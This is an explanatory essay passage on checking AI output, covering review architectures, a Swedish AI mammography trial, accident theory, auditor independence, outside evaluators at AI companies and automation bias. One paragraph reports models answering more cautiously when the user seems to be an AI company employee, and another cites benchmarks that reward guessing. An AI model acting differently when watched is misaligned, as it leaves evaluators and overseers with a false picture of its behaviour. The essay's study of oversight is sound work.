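The better choice depends on the stakes. If a good loan earns the bank £500 and a bad one loses it £10,000, the bank should require both approvals unless good applications outnumber bad ones by more than 20 to one. The stakes are reversed in publishing, where a failed novel costs little and a bestseller earns a great deal. If one publisher rejects a manuscript, the author can send it to the next, so publishers together form a polyarchy.

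A committee of three reduces both errors, but it takes more work. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weighed the gains from further evaluation against its cost. With two reviewers, the workload depends on how they are arranged. If 90 of 100 applications are bad, the second reviewer in a hierarchy sees the 26 the first passed, while in a polyarchy he sees the 74 the first rejected. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that organisations using a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy usually have a better alternative.

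A stronger result from engineering, the Moore–Shannon theorem, is that enough unreliable components, suitably connected, can make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991) considers it of little use for organisations because it requires an infinite number of components and therefore an infinite budget. The reviewers must also judge independently. If a manager signs whatever the clerk has approved, the second review doesn't change the bank's error rates, though the bank still pays for it.

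### Two radiologists and a computer

Few organisations know how often their reviewers are wrong, but breast screening programmes are an exception, because a cancer that radiologists miss often becomes apparent later. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In Germany the two radiologists work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then settle the case, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If the reviewers in the table worked like this, with a third deciding only when two disagreed, they would have the same error rates as the committee of three, but the third reviewer would see only 32% of cases.

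Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening detected about 70–72% of cancers. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few experienced radiologists to sustain it.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could help with both problems. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

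| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and did 44.2% less reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had left open whether the extra detections were due to chance. The full results made chance an unlikely explanation.

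Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. Doctors diagnose these between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to find them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

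The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and the results did rule that out. The trial gives good evidence that AI support does not lead to many more interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI support prevents them. The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because sensitivity also goes up when radiologists find more harmless cancers. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

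This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, which would have compared the program's answers with an answer key for stored images. MASAI compared two complete systems, including the radiologists, on women who had come for screening, and random assignment made the two groups alike. The women's later diagnoses also revealed cancers that screening had missed, which an answer key based on the radiologists' own readings could not have done.

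The program also has a far narrower task than a general assistant, since it examines one kind of image for one disease. The results apply to the version used in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version). A hospital that looked only at the cancers found by screening would think the newer version clearly better.

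Results can also depend on how radiologists use the program. In another Swedish trial, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. In South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each image, a study found that AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across these studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

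The bank could copy MASAI's design by randomly assigning disputes to two clerks or to the assistant and one clerk. Its equivalent of an interval cancer would be a settlement that seemed right at first but later turned out to be wrong. The bank would have to look for such errors, since a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to complain.

### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

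The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that added safeguards can cause accidents. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979 and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

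Perrow thought accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He called them "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. A safeguard adds one more part that can fail or interact with the others. Designers added a metal plate to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure, but in 1966 it came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

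From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their work would suggest. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing, crew members watched one another's work, and in an emergency decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Crews also had reason to admit mistakes. In an often-repeated story, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him.

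The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the good safety record to support the Berkeley group, but he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm also went to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong bell, which was the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

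Sagan later pointed out that people may take less care when they know somebody else is checking. Suppose one careful clerk misses 10% of wrong replies. Two equally careful clerks, working independently, would together miss 1%. If each relies on the other and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is hardly better than one careful clerk. If each misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful clerk working alone.

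The two schools contradict each other less than this history suggests. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations keep accidents rare, and had never claimed that all accidents could be prevented. Perrow accepted that several famous disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, came from ordinary management failures. His theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. The Berkeley studies covered mainly organisations with good records, so they cannot show whether organisations with bad records lacked the same practices.

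The bank can easily follow some of Perrow's advice by loosening the coupling. If it waits a day before paying each refund, a clerk who notices a run of wrong refunds can still cancel them. The delay adds little complexity, unlike a second AI model to monitor the first.

### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn those of other airlines.

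The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system, because few pilots would confess to the regulator that can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover accidents or crimes. People have sent in more than two million reports.

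Such reports cannot provide an error rate, since people choose what to report. If reports about one runway double, there may have been more near misses, or pilots may have reported a larger share of them. The reports are better at revealing dangers that nobody had thought to measure. The bank therefore needs to check a random sample of settled disputes to estimate how often the assistant fails. It also needs a way for clerks to report odd cases. If it punishes clerks for every mistake they overlook, they will soon stop reporting.

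AI developers have no comparable system. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents leaves out most near misses, from which other developers could learn before anyone is harmed.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks combined many mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency thought a security did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. This made the agencies a polyarchy, in which one agency's approval was enough. If three honest agencies each give the top grade to 20% of bad securities, and they err independently, a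 bank that can try all three will get the top grade for 49% of its bad securities.

The agencies also had a reason to be lenient, because strict ones lost business. Their models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and when prices did fall, many mortgages failed together. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

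Scholl expects the same from AI auditors that developers choose and pay. He is responding to a proposal by the non-profit Fathom that governments set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would separate factual questions from political ones, and supporters hope that competition would improve the auditors' methods. Scholl thinks auditors would compete on speed and cost instead. He adds that penalties for bad audits tend to be late and small, although he acknowledges that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its clients after Enron collapsed.

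Assigning auditors at random would stop clients from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve audits. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much a change in auditors' incentives can achieve. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

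### Outside evaluators at AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028.

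Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's audit was much more rigorous than the other's. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them.

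Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company instead lets outsiders see the evidence and report on it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. OpenAI promised to match the commitment, and in November it agreed with four outside organisations on assessments of its models.

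METR is less exposed to the rating agencies' conflict of interest. It relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, though the companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But it depends on the companies for that access, and they choose their own evaluators.

Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagree about how much this access can achieve. John Strand, who owns a security company, calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, welcomes the access but says that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that METR's staff may spend most of their time keeping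 up with internal documents.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them. Banks and regulators face the same problem. Rotating the auditors would reduce it, although new auditors would need time to learn how the company works.

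Models may behave differently when an evaluator is present. The research organisation Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. An evaluator who works from an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

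In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. A factory's auditor, by contrast, has an agreed way to measure smoke. Cotra thinks outside groups have a useful role but doubts that there is yet much for them to audit in the ordinary sense. On this view, evaluators have to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that other researchers can work out what a good test would be.

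### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that reports, or evaluators who later worked with a rival, would give away trade secrets.

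Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major cuts. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access and protection from retaliation.

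Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they conceal. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR had already publicly criticized Anthropic before these terms existed. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The same month, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the four developers it covered had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

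The next major report was much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

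Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what had caused the acceleration would help other developers go faster too, and so increase the risks that worried METR. That is a serious reason, but withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material the reason applies to.

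The report is mixed evidence that METR is free to publish unwelcome findings. It appeared while Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, which made the finding awkward, but Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors may like to hear that a company is progressing quickly. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, not chosen by METR, examine the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. This would resemble the repeated measurements in Gujarat, and it would reveal no more trade secrets to competitors than METR's report did.

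## How people adjust their trust in a machine that sometimes errs

Even with good auditors, the bank's clerk still has to decide which of the assistant's replies to read before they go out. He relies on the assistant too much if he sends a wrong refund that he should have checked, and too little if he spends the morning redoing replies that were almost certainly right.

Engineers worried that people would rely on automation too much or too little long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these mistakes "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

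Lee and See argue that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, an idea they trace to Muir's 1987 work. Trust alone doesn't determine whether people rely on a machine, since a clerk who distrusts the assistant may still send its replies unread when he has no time to check them. Lee and See also argue that people should adjust their trust for each of a machine's functions. If the assistant is more reliable on duplicate charges than on suspected fraud, or the reverse, a clerk who trusts it equally on both will be wrong about at least one.

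### When a check is worth its cost

Let $q$ be the chance that a reply is wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong reply goes out, $c$ the chance that a check catches the error, and $k$ the cost of checking. The clerk should check the reply if

$$q \times L \times c > k.$$

Suppose a wrong reply costs the bank £100, checking a reply costs £2 of the clerk's time, and the clerk catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves money when the chance of error is above 2.5%. At the high-street bank in the first section, the assistant fails on 0.25% of duplicate charges, 2% of cancelled subscriptions and 10% of suspected frauds, so the clerk should check only the suspected frauds.

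| Policy at the high-street bank | Cost of checking, per dispute | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £0.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Check everything | £2.00 | £0.20 | £2.20 |
| Check only suspected fraud | £0.10 | £0.60 | £0.70 |

Checking everything costs more than twice as much as checking nothing. But if a wrong reply cost £10,000, the clerk should check every dispute, because even a duplicate charge would then have an expected loss of £25. The bank still needs its random checks however much a wrong reply costs, in case the failure rates change.

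By this rule, a clerk who sends the assistant's reply about a duplicate charge without reading it has not over-relied on the assistant, even if the reply turns out to be wrong. Most experiments count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, because the researchers know which advice was wrong. The participants did not know this, and checking may not have been worth the effort for some of them.

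### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied what people do after watching an algorithm make mistakes. In the largest of their five experiments, 1,036 people recruited online forecast an American state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, given facts such as its population rank and number of major airports. A statistical model used the same facts. Each participant chose whether the model's forecast or their own would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for a perfect forecast and less for a worse one.

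Before choosing, some participants saw the results of ten practice forecasts. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, reports how many in each group then chose the model.

| Practice forecasts that participants saw | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Participants' forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. On average, participants earned 30 cents from their own forecasts and would have earned 49 cents from the model's. Yet those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them.

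Their loss of confidence was partly justified. The model ranked only six of the 50 states exactly right. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to get 30 right, while those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves. In every group, people thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, but most of those who were equally confident in both bet on themselves. Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it until they no longer trusted it more than themselves, and they then favoured their own judgement.

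The same happened when participants forecast how well business students had done, and when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would presumably keep using an algorithm if its advantage were large enough, but they did not determine how large it would have to be.

### Preferring an algorithm to other people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

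The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}.$$

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to an "algorithm", and 30% when it was attributed to "participants". Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore have moved to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The results were similar for forecasts of pop-chart positions (37% and 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

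People can prefer an algorithm to human advisers and still rely on it too little, as these participants did. The man weighed 164 pounds, and the algorithm's estimate was an average of several hundred guesses, which is usually much better than one person's guess. The participants should therefore have moved their own guesses more than halfway towards it.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's forecasts also chose it more often than not. Later writers often overlook this second result when they cite Dietvorst's study as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was weaker among professional forecasters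 too, who relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

Later reviews found that whether people favour AI depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person would respond more favourably to AI than another would to the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, which concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't feel that their case needs individual attention. If so, the bank's customers may welcome the assistant's help with a duplicate charge but want a person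 to handle a suspected fraud. We can't tell from these preferences whether people rely on AI too much or too little.

People who ask a language model questions are usually more like Logg's participants than Dietvorst's, because they seldom learn whether the answers were right, and mistakes they never discover can't reduce their trust.

### What readers infer from a fluent answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer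 was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. In a second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and began them with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. Readers were more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the opening words matched the models' confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate and they were better at spotting wrong answers.

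The researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, and the models answered only 50–63% of them correctly. On everyday questions, where a good model is nearly always right, readers who assume that every answer is correct will usually overestimate its accuracy only slightly. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the multiple-choice answers themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2024, but better models also write fluently when they are wrong.

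### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Expertise only partly protects people from a machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that Dratsch and colleagues had written. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. These figures do not compare wrong advice with no advice, so part of the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions reflects the benefit of the right ones.

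In a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, nearly all of the difference came from the three faulty cases, where the second group would have scored about 23 points lower. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output. The trial was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients than with written cases, though they also have less time.

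People can also get too little from good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,300 people in Britain tried to decide what might be wrong in a described medical case, using either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than the comparison group. Many had left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A hospital that knew only the models' score would have greatly overestimated how well patients would do with them.

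Users of AI agents must decide whether to approve actions as well as answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That could be a sensible response to an agent that is usually right, or it could be complacency. We can't tell which from usage records, because they don't show how many harmful actions the users missed.

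### Why review weakens as the machine improves

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They had grown used to answering "no" and did so too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) showed that most of the effect disappeared in a simple version of the task if people could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were accidental responses.

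The effect also occurs among experts doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists from the same clinic read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Reviewers also come to expect correct output. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures, so competing work was part of the problem. Both conditions work against the bank's clerk, because the assistant is consistently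 good and he has other work to do.

The clerk is therefore a component whose own error rates change with the assistant's. He can also turn a correct reply into a wrong one. The next table uses the miss rates from the baggage experiment and assumes that he overturns 1% of correct replies.

| Assistant's error rate | Errors the clerk misses | Wrong replies that get through | Right replies he spoils | Wrong after review |
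|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Review helps a great deal when the assistant is poor. When the assistant errs only 1% of the time, the clerk's review makes the replies slightly worse and costs the bank money. The exact point at which review stops helping depends on the 1% figure, which may be too high, since people used to answering "no" also raise fewer false alarms. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

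Even so, the last column falls as the assistant improves. Declining vigilance offsets part of the gain from a better machine, but not necessarily all of it. The danger is greatest when a small improvement brings a large loss of attention. If the assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the clerk's miss rate rises from 16% to 40%, the share of all replies that are wrong and get through rises from 1.6% to 2%.

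Reviewers may also lose some of their skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues followed Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such a growth in 28% of examinations before they began using AI, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop. If using AI does erode skill, the clerk will get worse at catching errors even if he pays full attention.

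### Whether a model can report its own doubts

If the assistant reliably flagged its doubtful replies, errors would be more common among the replies the clerk reads, and he would probably miss fewer of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why models so often guess instead. Part of the reason is the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from her name, so it can know the date only by having memorised it. Their analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model at this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

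Such errors are avoidable, because a model could answer "I don't know" instead. The usual grading discourages this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

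They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer will lose it $m$ points. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right then earns $p-(1-p)m$ on average, which is better than zero only if

$$p > \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine points, it should answer when it is more than 90% sure. The bank can work out its threshold from its own costs. If a wrong reply costs £100 and handing a dispute to a clerk costs £5, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 95% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points.

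OpenAI's post about the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

A leaderboard that does not penalize wrong answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model declined half of the questions, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Penalizing wrong answers removes the reward for guessing, but it does not by itself make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had not consistently improved.

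A model's internal probabilities may be more informative than what it writes. Research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found that reading them gave more accurate results than asking the model for its confidence, but suppliers do not always reveal these probabilities.

### Which remedies have worked

Showing people a model's confidence has had mixed results. Matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence helped readers judge those answers in Steyvers's study. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI system. Displaying the system's confidence led them to follow it more when its confidence was high, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. When its confidence was low, they were no better at the task than the system. People can use displayed confidence to decide which answers to check, but they still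 need a way to find the right ones.

Explaining a model's output has mostly done little to help people notice its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. When they also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy still fell by about nine points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The images often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but few clinicians seem to have taken that as a warning.

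Making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Those who were slowed down followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation at once, but they liked the system less. A first judgement can also cause under-reliance. Logg's participants all made one before they received advice, and research that she and her colleagues cite finds that people who have already made a judgement typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's view, when halfway would usually be better. The bank should therefore ask for a first judgement on disputes where its clerks are at least as good as the assistant, such as those involving an unfamiliar kind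 of fraud, and avoid it where the assistant is clearly better.

In Dietvorst's experiments, feedback on outcomes turned participants against the algorithm, even though it was the better forecaster. They saw the forecasts one at a time, and each mistake may have influenced them more than the algorithm's average performance. A monthly total that compares the assistant's errors with the clerks' might work better, though these experiments did not test one.

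Giving people a little control helped more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In one experiment, about half of the participants chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70% when they could move each forecast by as little as two points. At the bank, this would help only clerks who use the assistant too little, not those who already accept whatever it writes.

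When errors are rare, the most practical way to keep a checker looking for them is to plant more. Airport scanners sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a real bag's X-ray and then show the screener whether he caught it. The bank could similarly add known wrong replies to the clerk's queue, with a safeguard so that none reaches a customer. If 200 replies contain two real errors and the bank adds 20 planted ones, about one reply in ten will be wrong, which gives the clerk a reason to keep looking. At £2 per reply, checking the extra 20 costs £40. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the clerk will learn to spot only the planted ones.

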